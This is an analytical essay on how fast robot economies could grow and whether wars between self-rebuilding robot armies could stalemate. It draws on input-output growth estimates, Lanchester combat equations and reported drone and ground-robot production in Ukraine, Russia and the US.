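A wage is a poor measure of reproduction, however. It reflects what an employer would pay for a robot's work while human workers are scarce, and wages could fall a long way once robots were plentiful. The calculation also works only if someone else has motors to sell, because a robot that earned $240,000 picking fruit would not have made any.

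The note's main text says the first doublings might take on the order of a year, but its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". For comparison, the world's robot population most recently doubled in six years.

Later doublings could be quicker, because production usually gets cheaper as an industry produces more. Forethought estimates that the stock of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also describes a gradual start followed by many doublings. Davidson and Hadshar base their upper limit on biology. They think robot populations could eventually double in days or weeks because, in good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But flies and rats eat other living things, which have already made most of the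 complicated molecules they need. This makes them more like von Neumann's machine in its sea of parts than a factory that starts with rock. When Davidson and Hadshar extend the learning curves as far as the Earth's capacity for robots, their most aggressive case gives a doubling time of less than a second, a sign that the curves do not hold over that range.

### Binder's input-output method

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes a much more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The estimate starts with input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Military planners later used it to study how quickly American industry could prepare for a war with the Soviet Union.

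An economy with only one product shows how the calculation works. Suppose that making 100 units a year uses up 50 units as materials and wears out 10 units of equipment, and that the work requires 80 units of equipment in total. This leaves 40 units for expansion, so the equipment grows at a rate of 40/80, or 0.5 a year. In symbols,

λ = (1 − a − d) / k

where λ is the growth rate, and a, d and k are the materials, wear and equipment needed for each unit of output. Dividing 0.69 by a growth rate gives the doubling time, so a rate of 0.5 means a doubling about every 17 months.

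Binder's calculation covers 402 industries at once. The letters then stand for tables of numbers, and the equation becomes

(I − A − D)x = λKx

where x lists the output of each industry and I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. It was von Neumann, again, who worked out how to find the fastest rate at which all the industries in such an economy can grow together. At that rate, every industry makes exactly enough for the others to expand, and none has to wait for materials.

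Binder treats robots and computer chips as ordinary products that replace human workers. He finds that output could double roughly every year with the production methods of 2017. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years, and even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips makes little difference. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and because extra factories are useless without people to work in them.

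An economy growing at the maximum rate would make mostly machinery, metals, energy and buildings. The American economy makes too little of these to start at that rate. He calculates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* also lets production methods change, but only to ones that exist now or did in the past. Factories without people don't need office space or payroll systems. When the economy doubles in months, cheap machines that wear out quickly also make more sense, because a machine that lasts thirty years would spend most of its life as a tiny part of a much larger economy. Some older methods become useful again too. American industry in 1947 used more workers and less machinery to make the same amount of steel, so its equipment could reproduce itself faster, and robots could now do the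 work of those extra workers. Together, these changes give a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

Some of this would suit an army, which would have little reason to build a factory to last thirty years if the enemy was likely to bomb it within two. But the mixture of old and new methods still gets all its robots and computing from the 2017 part of the economy, since nobody in 1947 could have made them. So although an army could do without modern steelworks, it would still need modern chip plants.

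Feynman, commenting on this work, suggested smaller machines as another way to speed things up, since most industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. He calculated that a machine shop at one-fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks. The small shop could then build larger machines when needed. He named ovens and electric motors among the exceptions to this scaling.

### Energy and delay

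Each industry also has its own payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything that other industries use on its behalf. An economy can't grow faster than its slowest essential industry can replace itself, so a payback time of one year in that industry limits growth to 100% a year.

Energy has the longest payback time. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and climate damage would limit how much coal and gas could replace it. With today's fuels, and with factories running at emergency levels, he puts the payback time at about 0.11 years for oil and gas and 0.08 for electricity, compared with 0.05 for iron and steel. If today's solar panels supplied the power, the payback time for electricity would rise to almost 1.6 years. That alone would rule out doubling in less than about 13 months, and the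 economy as a whole would take about 17 months to double. Even if energy were free, machine tools and steel would still limit growth.

Better solar panels could change this. Most of the material in a modern panel helps it survive decades of weather. Later in his series, Binder sketches a system of thin panels, batteries and power lines that would last only a year but would generate as much energy in about ten days as it took to make. Once he includes the factories and the time needed to build them, the system could double in roughly ten days to a month. This estimate is a limit on the growth of one industry, and it relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet make on a large scale. He thinks vehicles, robots and chips could hold growth back more, because their supply chains are much longer and harder to analyse from basic physics.

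Delay matters more as growth speeds up. In the one-product economy, suppose that new equipment takes τ years to start working. The growth rate λ then has to satisfy

λ = r × e^(−λτ)

where r is the growth rate without any delay. If r is 1 a year, the economy doubles in about 8 months with no delay, 12 months with a delay of half a year, and 20 months with a delay of two years. Making the equipment twice as productive doesn't help much when the delay is long. With a two-year delay, it raises the growth rate by only about 40 percent.

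### Objections and replies

Construction time is therefore a serious objection, and Binder includes it in his calculation. He assumes that robots working around the clock could build a factory about as fast as Tesla built its Shanghai factory, which took 168 days. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* also leaves out the time that companies spend waiting for permits. That is reasonable for a government in a hurry, but some delays are physical. Concrete has to harden, and a new chip plant has to be adjusted for a long time before most of its chips work.

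He is less worried about ores. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would do little to slow growth. Copper is one of the harder cases, because the average mined ore has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to 0.5 percent today, but aluminium can replace it in most electrical equipment. This argument is good for an economy that can buy from anywhere but weaker for an army with no access to bauxite, the main ore of aluminium, because a material's price is a poor guide to the effect of having none.

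Chips have caused more disagreement. Binder told one reader that chip plants are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, so the economy could build extra plants to make up for their long lead times. The reader doubted that money could speed up such a complicated industry and thought chips might become the bottleneck after a few doublings. Binder acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail.

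Measuring in dollars is a deeper problem than any single material. Binder argues that the tables are detailed enough to follow physical quantities such as tons of steel quite closely. That is probably true of steel, but a million dollars of chips could be many simple ones or a few advanced ones, and the table treats them alike. The calculation also leaves out trade, so it assumes America could make everything it now imports at about the same cost as the things it already makes. He gets similar results for other rich countries, but they all buy from one another. An economy can therefore look self-sufficient in the tables even if it can't make the machine that prints its chips.

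Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other nineteen could do that one. This is a good reply for an economy, but an army that still needed people for one task in twenty could not keep operating once those people stopped working.

Most economists expect AI to add far less to growth than this. Binder interprets their forecasts as predictions that AI won't replace all human labour, and he accepts that they may be right. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and the person who reposted the interview on a forum commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was. That seems fair, since he starts by assuming the automation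 that sceptics doubt.

### The same figures in a war

All these estimates describe a whole economy at peace. In a war, much of the output would go into weapons and ammunition, which count as consumption because they don't build anything. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half of its output would double every 20 months. On the same arithmetic, an economy that spent three-quarters of its output on the war and reinvested the rest would take more than three years to double, even if the enemy destroyed nothing.

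Enemy fire would also lengthen the delays. A factory that has to move or wait for a new power line is like the economy with the two-year lag, where better machines make only a modest difference. Energy would be the tightest limit, and also one of the hardest things to protect because solar panels have to lie open to the sky.

Size is another difficulty, because none of this work shows that a system could be complete, grow fast and be small enough to hide all at once. The NASA team looked for a small factory with full closure, but assumed how fast it would grow. Binder calculates how fast an economy can grow, but his economy has 402 industries and covers a continent. A small factory is easier to hide than a continental economy, which would give the enemy thousands of targets, but it is more likely to lack something it needs.

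Rapid growth might make an endless war less likely. Binder notes that when an economy doubles every year, a head start of two years means four times the production. If it doubled every six months, the same head start would mean sixteen times as much. Two armies would stay evenly matched only if they began at almost the same time. Otherwise, the leader would probably win.

Growth would also have a limit. Forethought estimates that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times the number built by 2025. Reaching that total would take 30 doublings, or 30 years at one doubling a year. Each side in a war would reach its own limit sooner because it would hold only part of the land. After that, a short doubling time would help it replace its losses but not grow any larger.

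## Mathematical models of a war between forces that rebuild themselves

Two self-supplying armies could fight forever only if both kept replacing their losses. A few simple equations show when that is possible. Filling them in with round numbers illustrates how such a war would work, but the equations can't forecast one.

### The survival threshold

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, ask when humanoid robots that help to build more robots would multiply without relying on ordinary manufacturers. The answer depends on one number:

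P(a) = (r / δ) × exp(K × a)

Here, a is the number of working robots in billions, r is the number of new robots each robot adds per year when there are few robots, and δ is the yearly rate at which robots retire. K is positive if robots become more productive as their numbers grow, negative if they become less productive, and zero if their productivity stays the same. The population grows if P is above 1 and shrinks if P is below 1.

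In one of the paper's illustrations, K is zero, r is 0.13 and robots last ten years on average, so δ is 0.1. P is then 1.3, and the population grows. Zaccone and colleagues do not model war, but combat losses would raise δ. If an enemy destroyed robots at a further rate of 10 percent a year, δ would double and P would fall to 0.65. The robots would die out even though their factories worked as well as before.

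A faster-growing force could withstand far heavier losses. Economists have estimated that a robot economy in peacetime could double in size every year. An army growing at that rate could hold its numbers steady under fire that would halve it every year if it built nothing.

If K is positive, an army may need a minimum size to sustain itself, and below that size it would keep shrinking even after the fighting stopped. If r/δ is 0.9 and K is 0.1, the minimum is about 1.05 billion robots.

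The threshold combines all production into a single rate, and Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge that full autonomy would also require closure. The formula also keeps δ constant, but in a war the loss rate depends on how many enemies are still shooting.

### Two armies growing at the same rate

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations in which each army's losses depend on the size of the other. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains the version for aimed fire:

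x′ = −ay

y′ = −bx

The two armies have x and y machines, and x′ and y′ are the rates at which those numbers change. Each y machine destroys a machines of the x army per year, and each x machine destroys b machines of the y army. (The letter a no longer means the number of robots.)

The quantity bx² − ay² stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts positive, y can reach zero but x cannot, so the x army wins. Because army size is squared, it counts for more than the quality of the units. In MacKay's example, an army twice as large beats one whose units are three times as effective.

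Now let both armies also build new machines at the same rate, r:

x′ = rx − ay

y′ = ry − bx

The quantity bx² − ay² now changes at a rate of 2r times itself instead of staying constant. It therefore moves further from zero and never changes sign, so the army that would have won without factories still wins. Growth multiplies both armies by the same factor at every moment, so it changes neither the ratio between them nor the date on which the loser reaches zero.

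Suppose one side starts with 1.05 million machines and the other with 1 million, and each machine destroys one enemy a year. Without growth, the weaker side is gone after about 1.86 years and the winner has 0.32 million machines left. With r = 0.7, or doubling about once a year, the weaker side is gone after the same time, but the winner has 1.17 million machines left. Growth raises the two sides' combined losses from about 1.7 million machines to about 2.9 million.

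Making the two sides closer in size at the start prolongs the war surprisingly little. With a lead of one machine in a million, the stronger side still wins in just over seven years. Only a perfect tie prevents this, and no real war would stay that way.

Faster growth can make up for a smaller starting force, which can change the winner but does not lead to a stalemate. A side growing at 0.8 a year would beat one growing at 0.7 even if it began with 4 percent fewer machines.

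### Reinforcements from a safe home base

In models of forces that rebuild themselves, machines build machines, so a side that loses machines also loses production. Most published models of reinforcement describe human armies, which draw on an economy away from the battle. Taylor (1982), in *Theoretical analysis of the general linear model for Lanchester-type combat*, showed that a steady flow of replacements can change the whole course of a battle and make its outcome much harder to predict.

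*On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* (Vandenbroucke, 2024) applies this idea to entire wars. Each country starts with a stock of weapons and receives a fixed number of new ones in every period. A stalemate is possible if each side destroys exactly what the other receives, but it is unstable. If one side's stock falls slightly below its stalemate level, that side destroys less than the enemy receives, so the enemy's stock grows and does more damage.

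Vandenbroucke's main example is the Pacific War. Japan began it with about 1.36 million tons of warships against 0.89 million for the American Pacific fleet, but the American economy was five times as large. In the model, as in the war, later American production outweighs Japan's early lead. The model reproduces both countries' shipping losses well with just five adjustable numbers. But it does so only if each ton of Japanese shipping becomes more than twenty times as destructive after the Battle of Leyte Gulf in October 1944. Vandenbroucke suggests suicide attacks and land-based aircraft as the reasons. These are plausible, but a modeller in 1943 could not have known how large the increase would be. Vandenbroucke also had no monthly data on Japanese shipbuilding, so he chose a rate that made the fleet run out in the last month of the war.

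Bellany (1999), in *Modelling War*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that stalemate is the normal condition of modern war. He assumes that each side has a ceiling, the largest army its economy and population can support, and that reinforcements arrive faster when the army is further below it:

x′ = s(K − x) − ay

K is now the ceiling on an army's size, and s is the speed of supply. This small change makes a stalemate stable, because a defeat widens the gap between the army and its ceiling, so more reinforcements arrive and the army recovers. For two similar sides, the stalemate holds as long as a is less than s.

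Bellany estimated both rates for the Western Front in the First World War at 0.32 for a and 0.45 for s, which satisfies the condition. But his calculation uses a shortcut that is accurate only if the armies start out very small, and the British and French began with about 2 million men in the field and were growing toward about 5 million. Without the shortcut, the same data give about 0.40 for a and 0.37 for s, which just fails the condition. Bellany also supports his model with the way armies grew in five wars. The lecture notes *War Duration* point out that his equations produce that pattern only if both sides have the same kill rate and the same supply rate, which the notes call "two big ifs".

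His equation also implies that an army with no soldiers left would receive reinforcements at the fastest rate, because its home base would be untouched. A robot army that supplies itself could recover like that only if its factories survived the loss of all its fighting robots.

### Separate ceilings

A model closer to a self-supplying army combines machines that build machines with a growth ceiling, the largest stock that a side's energy, materials and territory can support:

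x′ = rx(1 − x/K) − cxy

y′ = ry(1 − y/K) − cxy

Each army grows at nearly the full rate r when it is small and stops growing at its ceiling, K. Losses depend on the sizes of both armies, because machines have to find their targets and a sparse army is harder to hit. The number c measures how deadly the fighting is.

Both sides persist if each can recover from near-extinction while the other is at its ceiling, K. The survivors multiply at the rate r and the enemy destroys them at the rate cK, so they recover when cK/r is below 1.

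If r is 0.7 a year, each side's ceiling K is 1 million machines, and c is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, then cK/r is 0.5 and each army settles at about 667,000 machines. Each side then loses about 156,000 machines a year, nearly a quarter of its force, and builds the same number, so in the model the war continues indefinitely.

If the fighting is four times as deadly, with c at 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, cK/r rises to 2, and any small lead grows until one side is at its ceiling and the other is halving every year. Slower rebuilding also leads to one side winning. With the original c but a doubling time of three years, as in an economy that spends most of its output on the war, cK/r is about 1.5.

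These losses are modest by current standards. Ukraine alone produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). Many were one-way weapons like the Zozulia, but the equations don't count drones used up in attacks. If each kill used up one of the attacker's drones, both sides' losses would double, and cK/r in the lasting war would rise from 0.5 to exactly 1. If each kill used up two, one side would win.

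Aimed fire makes the stalemate easier to upset. If each machine destroys a fixed 0.2 enemies a year, however few remain, and the growth rate and ceilings stay the same, each army settles at about 714,000 machines and recovers from small setbacks. A side that suddenly lost 40 percent of its machines would also recover, but one that lost half would not, because its remaining machines would face the same enemy fire with much less production to replace losses. If each machine destroyed more than about 0.23 enemies a year, which is a third of r, even a small setback would grow into defeat.

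The outcome is different if both armies draw on the same resources. With one shared ceiling, the equations become

x′ = rx(1 − (x + y)/K) − cxy

y′ = ry(1 − (x + y)/K) − cxy

Each machine now takes up room that either army could use. The growth terms are the same for both armies, so they cancel out in the ratio x/y, which grows at the rate c(x − y). The larger army's relative advantage therefore always increases, and lasting coexistence is impossible in this model, however slow the killing is. The war over scarce metal in Dick's "Autofac" ends in a similar way.

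If the two sides share some resources, so that each enemy machine takes up a fraction f of the room one of your own would, both sides last only if f + cK/r is below 1. In the example with 667,000 machines on each side, f must be less than half. In these equations, therefore, a war can be endless only if the machines are killed slowly, are rebuilt quickly and draw on largely separate resources.

Ceilings can matter more than starting numbers in published models too. *Modelling host population support for combat adversaries* (Zuparic, Shelyag and colleagues, 2022) describes two equally lethal forces that depend on civilian supporters, who withdraw their help when a force grows past a ceiling. In the paper's examples, a force that starts twice as large as its enemy loses when both ceilings are low and wins when both are higher. In another version of the model, equal ceilings produce a draw.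 The ceilings represent the patience of civilians, which an army without people would not need, but the examples show how a limit on support can overturn a large early lead.

### Space, chance and changing weapons

Real battles fit Lanchester's equations badly. The Dupuy Institute, which collects data on past battles, reports that the equations failed when researchers tested them on the Ardennes and Kursk campaigns of the Second World War. Speight notes that the square law gives the bigger force a large advantage, but that the historical record almost always fits a different form of the equations. MacKay cites a study of many battles in which an army's losses depended more on its own size than on the enemy's.

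This casts more doubt on the dates in the examples than on the main result. If Lanchester's equations use the exponents from that study, and the two sides grow equally fast and are equally effective, the larger army still pulls ahead, but more slowly.

*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) found that space can matter a great deal in simulations of drones defending a valuable target. In the simplest version of the model, destroyed drones still influenced how the others moved, and 21 defenders seemed to be enough. Two versions that corrected this needed about 52 and 65 defenders. The equations for growing armies are cruder than any of these because they leave out space entirely.

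Geography could shorten or lengthen a war. An army that has to guard mines, power plants and factories may have to divide its forces. If MacKay's larger army splits into two halves and the smaller but better army fights them one at a time, the smaller army wins with 58 percent of its force left. Spreading out can also protect an army, because an enemy that fires into an area without seeing its targets then hits fewer of them. If both armies in the deadlier example spread over four times as much land, c would fall from 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the war would last, as it does in the other example. Solar panels and mines may get less of this protection, since they are harder to hide than drones.

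Lanchester models also leave out chance. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes much of the mismatch between these models and real battles to random effects. *Stochastic modelling of combat with reinforcement* (1997) includes chance, so its model gives each side a probability of winning instead of a certain result. With chance included, a side that leads by one machine in a million would win a close war only about half the time.

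Random variation in individual losses would hardly disturb the larger stalemate, because it would change the size of an army of 667,000 machines by only about a thousand. A software fault or other event that hits many machines at once is a greater threat. If it disabled half of one army, it could end the war in the model with aimed fire, but not in the model where scattered survivors are hard to find.

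The equations also hold r, c and K fixed, so they leave out any learning by either side. *Differential Game for a Class of Warfare Dynamic Systems with Reinforcement* (Chen and Qiu, 2014) lets both sides plan their reinforcements in response to each other, but better weapons would change the war more. In the lasting war, a side that doubled its effectiveness while its enemy's stayed the same would win. An advantage that grew by 7 percent a year would reach that size in about ten years. If both sides doubled their effectiveness, cK/r would reach 1 and the stalemate would no longer be stable. Better defences would lower cK/r again, so an endless war would need attack and defence to improve at roughly the same rate throughout.

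Attacks on factories are the most serious omission, because a stalemate makes them easier. Bellany argues that when the front is stable, each side can safely divert some of its effort to attacking the enemy's supplies. With his First World War figures and equal ceilings, cutting one side's supply rate by about 30 percent would be enough to end the stalemate. He cites the Gulf War of 1990–91, when an embargo and weeks of bombing badly damaged Iraq's ability to resupply its army before the ground war began. People can also end a stalemate by deciding that the war isn't worth continuing, but an army without people would have nobody to make that decision.

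In the model with separate ceilings, halving one side's growth rate would defeat it. Lowering its ceiling would only make its army smaller, as long as the survivors could still multiply faster than the enemy destroyed them. Capturing a mine or a solar farm has a larger effect, because it lowers one side's ceiling and raises the other's. The side that is ahead can then use the captured resources to extend its lead, and the war begins to resemble the model with a shared ceiling, in which one side always wins.

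## What armies and factories can do without people today

The mathematical models describe machines that build their own replacements, but in the war between Russia and Ukraine, people still build the machines, by the million. Robots now carry much of the supplies to the trenches. The US armed forces, which are far behind in numbers, have begun printing drones on bases and at sea. Their experience shows which parts of the supply chain machines can already handle and which still depend on people or imports.

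### Drones built and drones lost

In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Other figures cover only FPV drones. *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) put capacity at more than 8 million a year. *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) gave a forecast of 6 to 7 million for 2026. In November, РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* ("Ukraine has made 8–9 million FPV drones this year") gave a higher figure. Capacity can exceed output, and officials have reasons to impress both allies and enemies, but all of these figures are several times the 2.2 million drones that Ukraine made in 2024.

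Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that the ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. Deliveries therefore rose by almost 270 percent, not 370, and they count only what one buyer received, not everything the factories made.

Ukraine's top commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Russia planned to build 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, or 20,000 a day, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, said in June that Russian companies could supply more than 15,000 a day, about as many as they supplied in a month in 2023, the state news agency TASS reported. If he is right, output grew about thirtyfold in roughly three years, doubling every seven months or so. That matches some of the bolder estimates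 of how fast a robot economy could grow, but Russia did it with human workers and foreign parts. A Ukrainian intelligence spokesman said in 2025 that Russia's drone makers were critically dependent on Chinese manufacturers for engines, microchips, control boards and navigation equipment, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025).

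Russia appears to build its larger weapons at close to the rate it uses them, as a lasting stalemate would require. Ukrainian military intelligence believes that Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them and has ordered more than 100,000 drones this year, as Katola reported in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026). NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* gives the same agency's estimate of up to 700 ballistic missiles in stock and about 110 new ones a month. These are Ukrainian estimates of figures that Russia keeps secret. If they are roughly correct, Russia could keep up its missile attacks for as long as its factories had workers, parts and money.

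Figures for drone losses are much poorer. A one-way drone is lost once it attacks, whether or not it hits anything, so production is probably a better guide to losses than counts of wrecks. Eaton and Thomas (2025), in *Fabrication at the Tactical Edge*, use a Ukrainian figure of 10,000 small drones lost per month. That is far too low for 2026, when Ukraine makes more than 20,000 a day. They also cite an estimate that electronic warfare, such as jamming, caused 75 percent of battlefield drone losses by June 2024. Technicians can sometimes defeat jamming by changing a drone's software or radio frequency, so the loss rate depends partly on how quickly people adapt the drones.

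### Ground robots

Robots have advanced most in transport over the past year. Trucks can bring supplies to distribution points in the rear, but drones attack vehicles that go further. Loads then move to pickups, to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally to soldiers on foot (Bidochko 2026, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*). Ground robots, mostly small wheeled or tracked vehicles, now cover much of this last stretch. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, they make up to 90 percent of deliveries. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots carried 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026. Both units have invested heavily in robots, so other units probably depend on them less.

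Ukraine's ground robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to defence ministry data in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (UNITED24 Media) puts the November figure slightly higher, at 31,769. Units earn points to spend on equipment when their missions are verified, so some of the growth may come from units logging their trips more thoroughly.

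Most of the early growth in missions came from more units taking up robots. According to Bidochko, the number of units using them rose from 117 to 230 between January and May, while monthly missions rose to 14,059. Each unit averaged just over 60 missions in both months. If the robots had needed less human help over time, the same crews might have managed more trips, but these averages show no sign of that.

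The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes one robot that made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours moving. That is almost five hours a trip but only about an eighth of the month. Loading, charging, repairs and waiting presumably took up much of the rest.

People also still steer most ground robots by remote control, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). Jamming, weather or terrain can cut the radio link. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the robot's range and can snap. Robots could avoid both problems by driving themselves, but crossing a battlefield is at least as hard as driving through a city and takes a lot of computing power. Bidochko cites an estimate by the head of the company Ark Robotics that no more than 1 percent of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. She adds that each extra drone generally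 needs another operator. Robots have moved people out of danger, but the army still needs most of them.

In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of ground-robot tasks are deliveries or evacuations, and 2 percent are combat. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat carried an armed robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it drove ashore and attacked targets. Ukrainian robots had captured a Russian position earlier in the year. A RAND commentary on that attack argues that infantry can climb, jump and wade across ground that stops a wheeled or tracked machine, and that robots will mainly support soldiers for now.

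Drones and mines destroy many of these robots. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that wrecked robots litter the roads to the city of Kostyantynivka. According to Bidochko, a Ukrainian manufacturer said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day. At that rate, a brigade would lose about 700 to 1,800 a year. The Modern War Institute reports that Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025. That would cover a year's losses for about 8 to 20 such brigades. Ukraine sent seven robots to rescue one soldier who had been trapped for 33 days, and the first six were destroyed on the way. An army trying to save lives would accept those losses, but in an army without people, the same rescue would mean losing six machines to recover one.

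Russian losses are harder to establish. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) compares that figure with the Ukrainian General Staff's tally of 3,213 since 2022. Hits that did not destroy the robot could explain part of the difference. Ukraine also says the losses have forced Russia to send troops and armoured vehicles on supply runs. A self-supplying robot army would not have this reserve if its robots ran out.

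### Repair and charging

In late 2025, a Ukrainian robot with a machine gun reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldier beside it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, it was remote-controlled and needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times over the mission. The robot kept soldiers out of a dangerous trench, but it could not have stayed there for a week without soldiers to service it.

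Ground robots need more repair than aerial drones because mud, rough ground and mine blasts damage their tracks, motors and controls. According to the Modern War Institute, the brigade workshops that repair and adapt drones also maintain these robots, and each workshop has 10 to 12 people. The institute also describes a repair vehicle that costs about $36,000, carries two technicians, a 3D printer and welding equipment, and can work for two days without resupply. The printer makes parts, but the technicians decide which part has failed and fit the new one. The institute suggests that small maintenance robots could be added to these workshops in the future.

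Charging is easier to automate. Commercial docking stations already let a small drone land, recharge and take off again with nobody present, which works well for inspecting a pipeline or a building site. The station still needs electricity, and somebody has to repair it when it breaks. Freeing a stuck robot is harder to automate. In November 2026, a photographer near Kramatorsk took a picture of members of a Ukrainian fire team helping a ground robot that had driven onto sand.

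### Printing drones near the front

Firestorm Labs, an American company, puts industrial 3D printers inside shipping containers. In summer 2026, one of these container factories crossed the Pacific aboard the amphibious assault ship USS Essex on its way to RIMPAC, a large naval exercise in Hawaii. Riley Ceder of Military Times reports that it made more than 1,000 parts and 12 FPV drones, in waves of up to 12 feet. Service members assembled the drones and helped print repair parts for the ship's crew. The drones later flew as the enemy in an exercise on shooting down drones. The production figures and the claim that repairs can now take hours instead of days or weeks come from a company release.

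A reporter for Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* visited one of the containers in San Diego and saw the neck braces, drone arms and giant wrench it had made. Firestorm's chief executive, Dan Magy, said a user could press print and come back 6 to 12 hours later to a finished job. The printers worked only in a nylon composite, although he planned to add other materials. Nylon is suitable for a drone's body, but not for its motors, battery, camera or chips.

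The US Army has tried the same equipment. *3rd Combat Aviation Brigade builds the future of drone-enabled aviation* (Laga, 2025), an official Army account, reports that soldiers in Georgia printed more than 90 different components in September 2025, then built and flew small FPV drones. Drone operators, drone repairers and machinists worked with outside specialists, and they also had to calibrate the drones and fit their sensors. This was a training exercise at a home base, where any missing part could come by road.

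Even a printer that runs perfectly needs a supply of raw material. Eaton and Thomas, both US Air Force officers, estimate that a shipping container could hold enough for 500 to 1,000 small drones. Replacing 10,000 drones a month would take 10 to 20 containers. A C-17 transport aircraft carries up to eight, so two or three flights would be enough, although they write 10 to 20 flights, perhaps by confusing containers with aircraft. At Ukraine's claimed rate of 10 million drones a year, the same calculation gives about 800 to 1,700 containers a month. Small FPV drones would each need less material, but motors and electronics would presumably have to be shipped as well. Eaton and Thomas think the main advantage of printing is that a few base materials can replace thousands of different spare parts, which simplifies the supply line.

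An army might find some of its material on the battlefield. In *Forward Fabrication*, Harden-Ploeger (2026), a US Army captain, proposes turning waste plastic into filament, the plastic thread that many 3D printers use. The article appeared in the Army's logistics magazine, but the proposal is his own, not an Army programme. Civilian projects already make filament from bottles and packaging, and he writes that Navy and Marine teams have tested similar machines. But much of an army's plastic waste comes from its soldiers' food and drink. A robot army would leave behind fewer bottles and more wrecks, whose mixed metals, burnt wiring and damaged batteries are much harder to reuse.

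Moving the last stage of production closer to the fighting also predates 3D printing. Eaton and Thomas describe how General Motors shipped trucks in pieces during the Second World War because a ship could carry 12 times as many that way. One of its plants, at Andimeshk in Iran, assembled 2,500 trucks a month with 5,000 local workers. The plant depended on American factories for the pieces, much as a container at sea depends on motors made by others.

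### Motors, magnets, batteries and chips

The US Army's SkyFoundry programme shows how hard some drone parts are to make domestically. The Army wants its own depots and arsenals to build 10,000 small, expendable drones a month. By Zelensky's figure, Ukraine makes that many in about nine hours. In October 2025, Lieutenant General Christopher Mohan, who was responsible for the Army's depots, said they could make wiring and some microelectronics but lacked the machinery to make brushless motors, the efficient electric motors that turn a drone's propellers (Judson, *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part*, 2025).

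Defense-Aerospace's *Army Pushes 3D-Printed Drone Production Through SkyFoundry Network* (2025), which draws on several other reports, describes how the Army divides the work. Rock Island Arsenal prints the frames. One depot is to wind motors and make wiring, and another is to handle batteries, final assembly and testing. Army leaders expected a new production line at Rock Island to make about 60 frames an hour, or 120,000 a year in ordinary working weeks, which would be enough for the whole programme. Each frame would cost less than $100. Reaching the monthly target would cost about $197 million, including about $75 million for motors and wiring. Printing had made the frames easier to produce than the other parts. Mohan said that 90 percent of drone parts came from China and Taiwan, and suppliers named camera modules and magnets as the hardest to replace.

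The magnets are small, but a brushless motor will not turn without them. In September 2026, the Army chose the American company Vulcan Elements to supply them, according to *Vulcan supplying rare-earth magnets for Army drone push* (Demarest, 2026). Vulcan's chief executive, John Maslin, who called magnet-making "phenomenally complex", said the company won because it was "decoupled" from China. That is the seller's own description, and Vulcan was still building its large factory in North Carolina.

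The same effort is under way for other components. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's programme manager told senators that it planned to bar Chinese batteries and motors from the drones it ordered in August 2026. That month it offered conditional backing for an $820 million expansion of domestic component production, according to TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts*. *Global Ordnance and Sparkz target US drone battery production in 2027* (Singsit, 2026) describes another deal, for battery packs, with production still a year away. Even with money, engineers and no enemy bombing its factories, the US government is taking years to bring production of a few kinds of part home. It is aiming to get parts from domestic or friendly suppliers, not to build a complete supply chain that runs without people.

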